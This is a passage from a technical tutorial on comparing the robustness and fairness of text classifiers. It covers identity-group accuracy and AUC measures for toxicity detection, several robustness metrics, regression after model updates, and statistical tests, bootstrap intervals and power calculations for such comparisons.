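|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.2% (0.1) | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Balanced labels | 89.8% (0.4) | 69.2% (0.9) |

The second classifier's accuracy is 2.4 points lower on average but 13.2 points higher on the worst group. The new training method did not address identities. Toxic comments are a minority in the dataset, and the standard classifier predicted "toxic" too rarely in general. Low worst-group accuracy can therefore come from ordinary label bias rather than bias against particular identities.

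The accuracies for single groups are more informative. These four pairs come from a third classifier, whose training aimed to keep the errors on toxic and non-toxic comments in balance:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| LGBTQ | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The classifier raises false alarms on more than a quarter of harmless comments that mention Black or White people, but on only 7% of those that mention Christians. Its lowest average accuracy among the 16 groups, however, is on *toxic* comments that mention Christians. Halving the false alarms on comments that mention Black people could therefore leave the worst-group accuracy unchanged. When two classifiers have different worst groups, their worst-group accuracies are measured on different texts, so a comparison needs the scores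 for every group. Some groups are small, and only 520 of the 133,782 test comments are toxic and mention other religions.

The measure is still in use, and *Robust Satisficing Ensemble* reports it for the same dataset. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) gives the accuracy of one fixed classifier as 44.0% on non-toxic comments that mention Black people and 60.1% on those that mention Muslims. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% after retraining a classifier to rely less on such cues. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because not every paper uses 16 groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), for example, includes an experiment with only four.

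Newer models' accuracy also varies widely between groups. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, accuracy at detecting toxicity ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the group the text was about. On the task of identifying that group, a small Llama model's accuracy differed by 42% between "black" and "white".

### Measures that don't depend on a threshold

Most toxicity classifiers give each comment a score, and the website that uses them decides how high a score counts as toxic. A different threshold can change every accuracy in the tables above. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures based on the scores themselves. They start from the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing would achieve. The measures differ in where the two comments come from:

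- **Subgroup AUC:** both comments mention the identity. A low value means that the classifier can't tell toxic from harmless comments within the group.
- **BPSN AUC** ("background positive, subgroup negative"): the harmless comment mentions the identity and the toxic one doesn't. A low value points to false alarms about the group.
- **BNSP AUC:** the toxic comment mentions the identity and the harmless one doesn't. A low value points to overlooked abuse.
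- **Negative average equality gap:** both comments are harmless, but only one mentions the identity. The gap is ½ minus the probability that the *other* comment scores higher. It is 0 if mentioning the identity makes no difference and 0.5 if comments that mention it always score higher. A positive version compares toxic comments in the same way.

The team compared versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Before version 6, the developers had added training comments to even out how often certain identity words appeared in toxic text. The team first used 77,000 template sentences:

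| Word | BPSN AUC: version 1 → 6 | Negative gap: version 1 → 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 → 0.84 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 → 0.98 | 0.47 → 0.41 |
| black | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.26 → 0.32 |

Version 6 is much better on "gay" by the first measure, because harmless sentences with the word outrank toxic sentences less often. It has hardly improved by the second, because these sentences still score higher than nearly all other harmless sentences. For "black", the gap grew slightly, though not enough to put sentences in the wrong order.

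On real comments, the AUCs were lower and varied more between identities. Of all the comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women and 28.4% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. These differences would distort a comparison of plain accuracy between the groups, but AUC doesn't depend on the proportion of toxic comments.

The developers had concentrated the extra training data on short comments, where the imbalance was greatest, so the team expected version 6 to improve most on those. The results varied by comment length and identity, which an overall AUC would not have shown. On comments of fewer than 100 characters, version 6 did better than version 1 for most identities, but on all comments together the two versions differed little. Performance did not improve even on short comments for some identities for which the developers had added no data, including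 Black and Asian.

*An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (2021) points out that Subgroup AUC and BPSN AUC tend to rise with overall AUC, so a better score for B may only mean that B is better everywhere. The equality gap doesn't have this problem. *WILDS* adds that Subgroup AUC in effect lets each group have its own threshold. If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every comment that mentions Muslims, its Subgroup AUC for those comments stays the same, but a website with a single threshold will remove many more harmless comments that mention Muslims.

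### Letting a program find the groups

Testers can only choose groups they think of, so several teams have tried to find groups automatically. Some methods cluster a classifier's errors or its internal representations. These clusters can be hard to interpret because they come without descriptions.

Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this by having a language model propose groups as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether a sentence contains "never". Their method works in four steps:

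1. The language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns.
2. A statistical test looks for patterns that occur unusually often with one label. Each pattern has to pass again on a part of the data that the first test did not use.
3. The program selects texts that contain the pattern but have a *different* gold label. If the classifier gives these the pattern's usual label more often than it does without the pattern, the classifier may be relying on it.
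4. A language model removes the pattern while trying to preserve the meaning, and the program checks whether the classifier becomes less confident in that label.

The first two steps concern only the data, so the result is the same for every classifier trained on it. In a large collection of sentence pairs, for instance, the odds of "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. The last two steps can reveal differences between two classifiers. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested and RoBERTa on six, and RoBERTa was not affected by the patterns associated with "contradiction". For sentiment, the method found patterns in the data but none that the classifiers used, so a subpopulation defined by a suspicious word isn't enough to show that a classifier relies on that word.

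Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *MODELDIFF*, look directly for groups on which two training methods differ, even if both get the answers right. They reason that two models that use different features will depend on different training examples. For each test example x, they train many models on random subsets S′ of the training data and approximate the error as

f(x, S′) ≈ θₓ · 1(S′),

where 1(S′) is a list of ones and zeros that records which training examples were in the subset. The weights θₓ estimate how much each training example affects the prediction for x. The team calculates such weights for both methods and subtracts from A's weights the part that runs in the same direction as B's. They then look for the main patterns in what is left, and collect the test examples that best fit each one. A person inspects these groups, guesses what they have in common, and tests the guess with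 an edit.

In one comparison, method A used randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training pictures and method B did not. One of the groups consisted of spiders on webs. When Shah and colleagues added a web to random pictures, confidence in "spider" rose by 15% on average for A's models and by 1% for B's. A therefore relied more on this shortcut, even though it was more accurate (89% against 81%). They demonstrated the approach only on pictures. The first step also applies to text, but it requires training many models, and a common feature may be harder to spot in a group of reviews than in a group of photographs.

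A clinical study unrelated to text gives an idea of how unstable results can be when a tester compares many groups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die, using 158 groups fixed in advance. The difference between the models clearly exceeded the chosen minimum in nine groups, but eight of these were heart patients or subsets of them, so they hardly count as separate findings. Only 57 of the 156 groups for which the calculation was possible were large enough for a reliable test, and none of those 57 was defined by three properties.

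Adu Bonsu also checked whether the ranking of the groups was similar in a second part of the data. The rank correlation was 0.032, which is practically no agreement. However, one ranking used only the difference between the models and the other also took the death rate into account, so some disagreement would have been likely even with perfectly stable results. Still, testers should not rely on such a ranking from a single test set. They should use one half of the data to find weak groups and the other half to measure them.

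### Natural text or control over the cause

When a classifier performs differently across subpopulations, the cause remains uncertain even after matching and regression, whereas a changed answer after a perturbation must come from the edit, if only from a side effect such as clumsy wording. Edits can also supply texts that are too rare to find in existing data. For example, few comments in CivilComments mention several identities at once, and *WILDS* suggests generating such comments from templates.

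On the other hand, editing a review from 2012 can't turn it into what its author would have written in 2024. Subpopulations can also show how much a weakness matters in practice, because each makes up a measurable share of the data. In the example with A and B, long texts lower A's overall accuracy by two points if they make up 10% of the texts, and by ten points if they make up half. A perturbation test doesn't show this, because the tester decides how many texts to edit.

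The two methods work well in sequence. If A does worse than B on long reviews, the tester can add neutral sentences to short ones, such as a description of the cinema. If A loses as much accuracy on the padded reviews as on naturally long ones, length is the likely cause. If the padding makes no difference, the tester should examine the topics and labels of the long reviews.

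## Measuring which classifier is more robust

Once both classifiers have answered every example in the before-set and the after-set, the tester has to choose how to compare the results, and different measures can favour different classifiers. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Classifier A scores 80% on ordinary pictures and 75% on changed ones, while B scores 90% and 76%. A loses 5 points and B loses 14, so Taori and colleagues would call A more robust. But B is more accurate on both sets, so someone who only wants correct answers should choose B.

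### Seven measures

In the formulas below, *before* is a classifier's accuracy on the original set and *after* is its accuracy on the edited set. *Lost* is the share of all pairs in which it gets only the original right, and *gained* is the share in which it gets only the edited version right.

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| After-set accuracy | after | How often is the classifier right on edited text? |
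| Drop | before − after | How many points does the edit cost? |
| Relative drop | (before − after) / before | How large is that cost compared with the original accuracy? |
| Difference in drops | drop of A − drop of B | How much more does the edit cost A than B? |
| Flip rate | pairs with a changed answer / all pairs | How often does the edit change the answer? |
| Failure rate | lost / before | Of the examples it first got right, how many does it now get wrong? |
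| Share of above-chance accuracy kept | R = (after − chance) / (before − chance) | How much of its advantage over guessing survives? |

The drop in correct predictions after perturbation is the number lost minus the number gained, whereas the failure rate leaves out the gains. The failure rate equals the relative drop plus the number gained divided by the number correct before perturbation, so it can never be lower than the relative drop.

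Kamp and colleagues published accuracies but not how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. On T3, the sentence-trained classifier got 65.2% of the originals right and 42.4% of the edited versions wrong, so its failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 65%.

How to interpret the flip rate depends on the type of edit. If there are only two labels and the edit preserves the correct one, every flip either introduces an error or corrects one, and a robust classifier has a flip rate near zero. If the edit reverses the correct label, as in T1, a perfect classifier has a flip rate of 100%.

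Even the plain drop can be confusing. *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) subtracts in the opposite order, so its "robustness" is usually negative, and a lower value is worse.

The relative drop treats rises and falls unequally. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, point out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a relative drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −700%. If the original score is zero, the measure is undefined. This matters most when someone calculates it for each question and then takes the average. They propose Cohen's h instead, which is

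h = 2 arcsin √after − 2 arcsin √before.

Divided by π, it runs from −1 to 1, and the two changes above become −0.5 and 0.5.

Ackerman and colleagues also show that a small average change can hide larger changes on individual questions. When they reworded factual questions in several ways for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, its accuracy fell only from 0.37 to 0.33. The average of h/π was −0.04, but the average of its absolute value was 0.15, because rewording raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others.

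A tester choosing a classifier for practical use can combine the before and after accuracies. If a share m of the texts will resemble the after-set, the expected accuracy is before − m × drop. For the two image classifiers, this gives 80 − 5m for A and 90 − 14m for B, so B stays ahead even if every picture is changed.

### Kamp and colleagues' results recalculated

The table shows some of these measures for T1, T2 and T3. The fifth column is each token-trained classifier's drop minus the sentence-trained one's, so a negative number means the token-trained classifier had the smaller drop. R is calculated assuming a chance level of 50%.

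| Test | Classifier | After-set accuracy | Drop | Difference in drops | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Token-trained | 83.2% | 4.3 | 1.6 | 89% |
| T1 | Token-trained with CRF | 85.6% | 2.2 | −0.5 | 94% |
| T1 | Sentence-trained | 80.8% | 2.7 | | 92% |
| T2 | Token-trained | 83.0% | −7.0 | −6.8 | 127% |
| T2 | Token-trained with CRF | 76.0% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 90% |
| T2 | Sentence-trained | 64.0% | −0.2 | | 101% |
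| T3 | Token-trained | 68.3% | 7.7 | 0.1 | 70% |
| T3 | Token-trained with CRF | 67.2% | 6.8 | −0.8 | 72% |
| T3 | Sentence-trained | 57.6% | 7.6 | | 50% |

On T1, the sentence-trained classifier loses less accuracy than the plain token-trained one but is less accurate after the edit. The choice between them depends on whether a smaller drop or higher accuracy on the edited sentences matters more.

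The case for the CRF version looks weak by the difference in drops. It wins by 0.5 points on T1 and 0.8 on T3, and loses by 3.2 on T2. Over all 500 pairs, its accuracy falls by 4.2 points and the sentence-trained classifier's by 4.1. (The plain version does best on this count, at 3.4, but only because of its odd gain on T2.)

By R, the CRF version is much more robust on T3, with 72% against the sentence-trained classifier's 50%. The two lose almost the same number of points, 6.8 and 7.6, but the CRF version starts 24 points above chance and the sentence-trained classifier only 15.2, so the sentence-trained classifier loses a much larger share of its lead over chance. R therefore mostly reflects the gap between the classifiers before any sentences were edited. It also depends on 50% being the right chance level.

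### When a classifier favours one answer

A program that always answers "argument", regardless of the text, scores 100% before and after the edit on T2 and T3, so its drop is zero and its R is 100%. On T1 it goes from 100% to 0%, because every gold label in the after-set is "no argument".

A milder bias is harder to notice. Suppose a program labels a random 85% of sentences "argument". It scores 85% on both sets of T2 and T3, higher than any classifier in the study scored on those tests. On T1, its score falls from 85% to 15%.

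T1 can reveal label bias because it contains both labels, but its drop is a poor measure of robustness. The before-set accuracy is the share of arguments that the classifier labels correctly, and the after-set accuracy is the share of non-arguments it labels correctly. The difference between them mainly shows which label the classifier predicts more often. For example, a coin toss would score 50% on both sets and have no drop.

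The sum of the before and after scores is more useful than their difference. Before + after − 100 is 0 for a coin toss or a constant answer, and 100 for a perfect classifier. On T1, it is 73.4 for the CRF version, 70.7 for the plain token-trained classifier and 64.3 for the sentence-trained one. All three answered "argument" for between 51% and 52% of the T1 sentences, so a general preference for that answer can't explain why the token-trained classifiers did better. This is better evidence for them than any of the drops, but it is available only for T1, because T2 and T3 contain no sentences without an argument.

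The same gap in the data makes the chance level doubtful. A guesser who picks each answer half the time scores 50% on T3, but a guesser who follows the proportions in AURC-8, where 4,500 of 8,000 sentences are argumentative, scores 56.25%. A program that always answers "no argument" scores 0%. The choice changes R a great deal:

| Chance level on T3 | R: token-trained with CRF | R: sentence-trained |
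|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 88% |
| 50% | 72% | 50% |
| 56.25% | 62% | 15% |

With a chance level of zero, R is simply 100% minus the relative drop. Nothing in T3 itself says which row is right.

The best remedy is to balance the labels by editing as many non-argumentative sentences as argumentative ones in the same way. A classifier that always gives the same answer then scores 50% on both the original and the edited sentences. The tester should also report the drop in accuracy for each label. If shortening sentences makes a classifier answer "no argument" more often, its accuracy falls on arguments but rises on the other sentences, so the overall drop may be close to zero.

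If the classifiers produce scores, the tester can use a threshold-free measure such as the AUC. The AUC requires examples of both labels, so the tester can't calculate it for T2 or T3 as they stand. For similar reasons, *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of fake-news classifiers, reports average precision and an F1 score on samples with matched label proportions.

A third option is to recentre the scores. The tester takes separate, unedited examples with equal numbers of both labels and finds the threshold at which each classifier labels half of them "argument". This might be 0.70 for A and 0.45 for B. The tester then subtracts each classifier's threshold from all its scores, so that zero becomes the threshold for both. Each classifier's threshold has to stay the same for the before-set and the after-set, because recomputing it for the after-set would remove part of the edit's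 effect.

With a token-trained classifier, the tester first needs a single score for each sentence. One option is the highest probability of "argument" that the classifier gives any word in the sentence, which matches the rule that one marked word is enough to label the whole sentence "argument".

### Several measures in one study

*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually wide range of measures. Its classifiers read the record of a medical article and assign labels from a set of 61, such as "case report" or "randomized controlled trial". An article can have several labels.

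The labels should depend on how researchers did a study, not on the disease they studied. To test whether they do, the team used a program to replace terms for diseases, drugs, body parts and the like in 33,205 test articles with other terms of the same kind. For example, "colorectal cancer" might become a type of bladder cancer. The program also deleted, inserted or swapped random words.

The study compared a baseline with three other ways of training. Masking replaces the medical terms in half of the training articles with general markers such as "disorder". Adversarial training penalizes the classifier for keeping information about the topic. The third method combines masking and adversarial training.

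The two components of F1 are called precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier finds). The table gives the figures over all labels together:

| Measure | Baseline | Masking | Adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 before the edit | 0.668 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| F1 after the edit | 0.573 | 0.601 | 0.576 | 0.604 |
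| Drop in F1 | 0.095 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| Failure rate | 25.4% | 20.6% | 25.3% | 19.9% |
| Precision after the edit | 0.649 | 0.647 | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| Recall after the edit | 0.513 | 0.562 | 0.533 | 0.575 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve after the edit | 0.637 | 0.659 | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Calibration error after the edit | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.162 | 0.176 |

The drop in F1 doesn't show whether the combined version or masking alone is more robust. The failure rate is slightly lower for the combined version, but it counts only correct labels that the classifier found before the edit and missed afterwards. It doesn't count wrongly added labels, so a classifier that attached all 61 labels to every article would have a failure rate of zero.

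Part of the combined version's advantage over the baseline may come from assigning labels more freely. Its recall is higher and its precision lower, both before and after the edit. However, it also has the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds, and this suggests that part of the improvement is real.

Calibration error measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. The baseline has a lower calibration error than either version with masking. A library that assigns labels automatically might choose the combined version, while one that sends doubtful cases to a person might prefer adversarial training alone.

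The table also shows answers changing in both directions. The baseline's recall fell from 0.658 to 0.513, a relative drop of 22%, but its failure rate was 25.4%. The failure rate is higher because the baseline also found some labels after the edit that it had previously missed, about 2% of all correct labels.

### When the classifiers start from different accuracies

The size of a drop also depends on a classifier's starting accuracy. A classifier that scores 52% on a balanced two-label task can lose only two points before it reaches chance level. A high starting accuracy can also make the drop smaller. Suppose an edit halves the odds of a correct answer for every classifier. A classifier that starts at 90% has odds of 9 to 1, which fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. One that starts at 70% falls to 53.8%. Their drops are 8.2 and 16.2 points, even though the edit halves the odds for both.

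Taori and colleagues therefore ask whether a model does better than its starting accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the answer effective robustness:

ρ = after − β(before).

Here β(before) is the after-set accuracy that is typical of ordinary models with the same before-set accuracy. To estimate it, they plotted the two accuracies of 78 standard image models and fitted a straight line on a log-odds scale:

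log(β / (1 − β)) = c + d × log(before / (1 − before)).

If halved odds are the trend, the comparison of two invented classifiers could look like this:

| Classifier | Before | Expected after | Actual after | Drop | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 81.8% | 80% | 10 | −1.8 |
| B | 70% | 53.8% | 58% | 12 | 4.2 |

A has the smaller drop, but B does better than expected and A does worse. A is still far more accurate on both sets.

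For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the after-set accuracy of a model with a special training method minus that of the same model without it. The two measures can have opposite signs, and a training method is worth using only if both are positive. Models trained against adversarial changes averaged 6.7 points above the trend on one set of video frames, but among models of one common design, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points.

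*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to text. It tested over 350 models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other sets of questions. Models with full training on SQuAD followed nearly the same trend between accuracy on SQuAD and accuracy on the other sets, whatever their size or design, including those trained with methods meant to improve robustness. Models that had seen no SQuAD questions, or only a few in the prompt, were well above the trend. The best model on SQuAD was over 10 points more accurate there than the best model with examples in its prompt, but about as accurate on the other sets, so its larger drop came from its higher accuracy on SQuAD.

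These studies used naturally different data, and a trend found there need not hold for edited sentences. There are other limits too:

- The trend has to fit. On one of Taori and colleagues' four collections of new pictures, the standard accuracies explained only 83% of the variation, compared with at least 95% on the other three. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) also plots F1 averaged over the labels, because accuracy may respond too little when the label proportions change.
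- The before-set has to be equally familiar to both classifiers. According to *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), two standard test sets led to contradictory conclusions about models with different training data. The paper proposes using a test set from each source and correcting for both.
- Two classifiers can't supply their own trend, because a line can pass through any two points.

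The second limit is less of a problem for Kamp and colleagues, whose classifiers all learned from the same sentences. The third rules out a correction based on their table, which has only three averages per test. They would need many more classifiers with a wide range of accuracies, which they could perhaps get by training on smaller parts of AURC-8.

### New errors after an update

Sometimes a developer compares two classifiers in order to replace one with the other. Users may then notice the sentences that worked last week and now fail, even if the new classifier makes fewer errors in total. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measure this as

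N = examples that the old classifier gets right and the new one gets wrong / all examples.

N is called the negative flip rate. It is measured by changing the classifier while keeping the text the same. The table shows the results of replacing a BERT-base classifier that had an accuracy of 90.76% on the Quora question pairs. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| New classifier | Accuracy | New errors | Newly correct |
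|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base with another seed | 90.56% | 2.32% | 2.12% |
| BERT-large | 91.11% | 2.82% | 3.17% |
| RoBERTa | 91.25% | 1.98% | 2.47% |
| ELECTRA | 91.35% | 3.20% | 3.79% |
| ALBERT | 90.73% | 3.78% | 3.75% |

BERT-large gains a third of a point in accuracy but introduces new errors on about eight times that share of examples. Most of these errors can't be attributed to the larger model size, because changing only the random seed produces nearly as many. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found the same pattern in tasks with more complex outputs, where up to three in ten of a new system's errors were ones the old system hadn't made.

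Xie and colleagues used CheckList tests to find where the new errors occur. Their original BERT-base classifier passed every case in a test that replaced adjectives with synonyms. One BERT-large classifier failed 42% of them, and the average failure rate over five seeds was 77%. In the test about "before" and "after", N was zero only because the old classifier had failed every case, so no new errors were possible.

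*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) avoids such misleading zeros by dividing by the number of examples the old model got right. By this definition, BERT-large's rate above would be 3.1% instead of 2.82%. The two rates differ much more when the old model is weak. If it is right half the time, Sheng and Lu's rate is twice as high, so researchers have to state which definition they use.

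In a study of language model updates, the old model's low confidence only partly explained the new errors, particularly on harder tasks. A developer therefore can't find these errors just by checking the examples the old model was unsure about. The prompt also matters. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which examines language models as judges of search results, one prompt produced much higher rates than another for nearly all model families.

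When comparing the robustness of classifiers A and B, the developer should count the messages that A classifies correctly and B gets wrong, both before and after the messages are perturbed. B's performance may drop less overall even if B fails on misspelled messages that A classified correctly.

### What to report

A comparison should include at least the following:

1. The main measure, chosen before running the classifiers. The difference in drops suits a label-preserving edit. For a label-changing edit, the share of pairs with both answers right is better, as in contrast-set consistency.
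2. Each classifier's accuracy before and after the edit, separately for each gold label, with the number of examples.
3. The difference in drops and the order of subtraction.
4. The lost and gained answers of each classifier.
5. A threshold-free measure, if the classifiers produce scores and both labels occur.
6. The new errors on both sets, if one classifier is to replace the other.

Readers can calculate the relative drop, the failure rate and R from these figures, using the chance level they think is right. Effective robustness also needs a trend line, so a tester who reports it should show the other models and how well the line fits them.

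## Telling a real difference from chance

If classifier A has a smaller drop than classifier B on 200 pairs, the difference may be due to chance, either in the choice of pairs or in the random seeds used for training.

### Two sources of chance

Whether both sources matter depends on the claim. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, distinguish three kinds of comparison, which correspond to three claims about robustness:

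- "A lost fewer points than B on these 200 pairs." This is a count, and chance doesn't come into it.
- "A would lose fewer points than B on pairs of this kind." The 200 pairs are now a sample, so it matters which ones the tester happened to write. The seeds don't matter, because A and B are finished. A company choosing between two existing classifiers needs this kind of claim.
- "Method A produces more robust classifiers than method B." Anyone who uses the method will get a new classifier, so the choice of pairs and the training runs both matter. Kamp and colleagues make this kind of claim about token-level training.

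The standard error of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the true value. Suppose the difference between the two classifiers' drops has a standard error of 4 points from the choice of test pairs and 2 points from variation between training runs. The combined standard error is √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5 points. Doubling the number of runs lowers it to 4.2, while doubling the number of pairs lowers it to 3.5. Without more pairs, no number of extra runs can bring it below 4.

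### McNemar's test

McNemar's test compares two finished classifiers on the same examples. Suppose they answer 200 examples as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 136 | 24 |
| A wrong | 12 | 28 |

A scores 80% and B scores 74% on the same 200 examples. The 164 examples on which both are right or both are wrong don't help to decide which is better, so the test uses only the other 36. A alone is right on 24 of these, and B alone is right on 12. If A and B were equally accurate in general, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these 36 examples. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 0.07. This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this 6-point gap is not quite significant.

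Card and colleagues give a quicker version of the test, which in this case is

χ² = (24 − 12)² / (24 + 12) = 4.

This gives p = 0.046, which *is* significant. The formula is an approximation that works best with many disagreements, while the coin-toss calculation is exact. A tester should choose one before seeing the data.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

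SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two classifiers' results. In the table r is 0.50, and the 95% interval for the gap is 6 points plus or minus 5.8. If the tester had used a separate set of 200 examples for each classifier, r would be 0 and the interval would be plus or minus 8.2. The pairing makes the comparison more precise at no cost, because both classifiers find many of the same examples hard.

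McNemar's test can compare A with B on the after-set, or one classifier's answers before and after the edit. It can't test the difference in drops, which involves four answers per pair. Testing each drop separately, as people sometimes do, doesn't test that difference either. Suppose that, on 200 pairs, A loses 21 correct answers and gains 9, while B loses 19 and gains 11. A's drop is 6 points (p = 0.04) and B's is 4 points (p = 0.20). The difference in drops is only 2 points, and if the two classifiers' changes are unrelated, its 95% interval runs from about −5.5 to 9.5, so these results don't show that the edit hurts A more than B.

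### A bootstrap for the difference in drops

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples by drawing new samples from the existing one.

1. For each pair, score A's change as 1 if it lost a correct answer, −1 if it gained one and 0 otherwise. Do the same for B, and subtract B's score from A's. The average of these numbers is the difference in drops.
2. Draw 200 pairs at random from the 200, putting each one back before the next draw. Some pairs will appear several times and others not at all. Calculate the average again.
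3. Repeat the second step 10,000 times and sort the results. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

The tester has to resample all four answers to a pair together, because resampling A's and B's answers separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary when there are many questions and the score is a simple average, since the standard error formula gives nearly the same interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that both methods give intervals that are too narrow on small test sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem was worse with fewer questions, and it also affected paired comparisons. In the extreme case where neither classifier changes an answer on a test of 30 pairs, every bootstrap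 sample gives a difference of zero, so the interval has no width.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of possible accuracies and update it with the results. Their simulations favoured this method by drawing the true accuracies from the same starting range, but it generally did at least as well as the standard formula when they changed the range. The choice of method probably matters little for a test with 200 pairs, but it can matter a good deal for a slice with 30 examples.

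### Edits that share a source

Suppose a tester makes five edits of each of 40 sentences. This gives 200 pairs, but a classifier that fails on one version of a sentence will often fail on the others too. The bootstrap should therefore draw 40 sentences at a time, each with all its edits. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. Sentences from one template should also be drawn together.

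If each source has m edits, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With five edits and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 200 pairs are worth about 67 independent ones. Miller compared standard errors with and without this correction on three sets of questions given to Anthropic's models. The corrected ones were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.0 times as large.

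Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect directly. A small language model answered school mathematics problems generated from templates, and Qiu drew 100 problems at a time from different numbers of templates. The table shows how much the score varied between draws, and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the true score:

| Source of the 100 problems | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary interval | Bootstrap over templates |
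|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 problem each | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 templates, 2 each | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 templates, 5 each | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 templates, 10 each | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

Resampling whole templates helps a lot, but with ten templates the intervals are still too narrow. Qiu got better results by estimating ρ from other templates in advance and widening the ordinary interval accordingly. These figures are for one model's accuracy. For a difference in drops, the tester has to estimate ρ from the difference scores, where it may be lower because the subtraction removes some of what makes a source easy or hard.

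This problem can arise in the competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), where entrants predict whether a language model solves a mathematics problem robustly. The organizers plan to compare entries with McNemar's test and a bootstrap over test examples. The roughly 240 test examples combine 30 problems with at least eight models. If the organizers resample the examples one by one, their intervals will probably be too narrow.

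A similar problem limits the conclusions from T1, T2 and T3. Their sentences cover only two topics, so a claim about arguments on any topic rests on a sample of two topics. Resampling can't fix this, so the tests would need to cover more topics.

### How many pairs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%.

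Suppose the edit changes whether each classifier is right on 15% of the pairs, independently of the other classifier. If the drops are small, the variance of each classifier's change score is about 0.15, so the difference between the two scores has a variance v of about 0.30. With n pairs, the 95% interval is

± 1.96 × √(v / n).

For 200 pairs, this is plus or minus 7.6 points. The number of pairs needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% power is

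n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ².

The 1.96 keeps false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 raises the power from 50% to 80%.

| True difference in drops | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 235 |
| 5 points | about 940 |
| 3 points | about 2,600 |
| 0.8 points | about 37,000 |

The last row is the CRF version's advantage over the sentence-trained classifier on T3, a test with 200 pairs.

These numbers depend on v, which the tester can estimate from a small trial. If the edit changes correctness on only 5% of pairs, about 310 pairs are enough to detect 5 points. If the two classifiers' changes have a correlation of 0.5, v halves and 470 pairs are enough. (Miller works out that detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy takes 969 questions. This contains a slip in subtracting the correlation, and on the stated assumptions the answer is about 730.)

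A test with low power misses most real differences and overestimates those it finds. With 200 pairs and a true difference of 5 points, the power is only 25%. The result is significant only if the observed difference exceeds 7.6 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by at least half. Card and colleagues give a similar example with 500 examples, where one classifier is 2 points more accurate and the two agree on 90% of the examples. The power is again about 25%, and significant results exaggerate the difference by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, the power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1.

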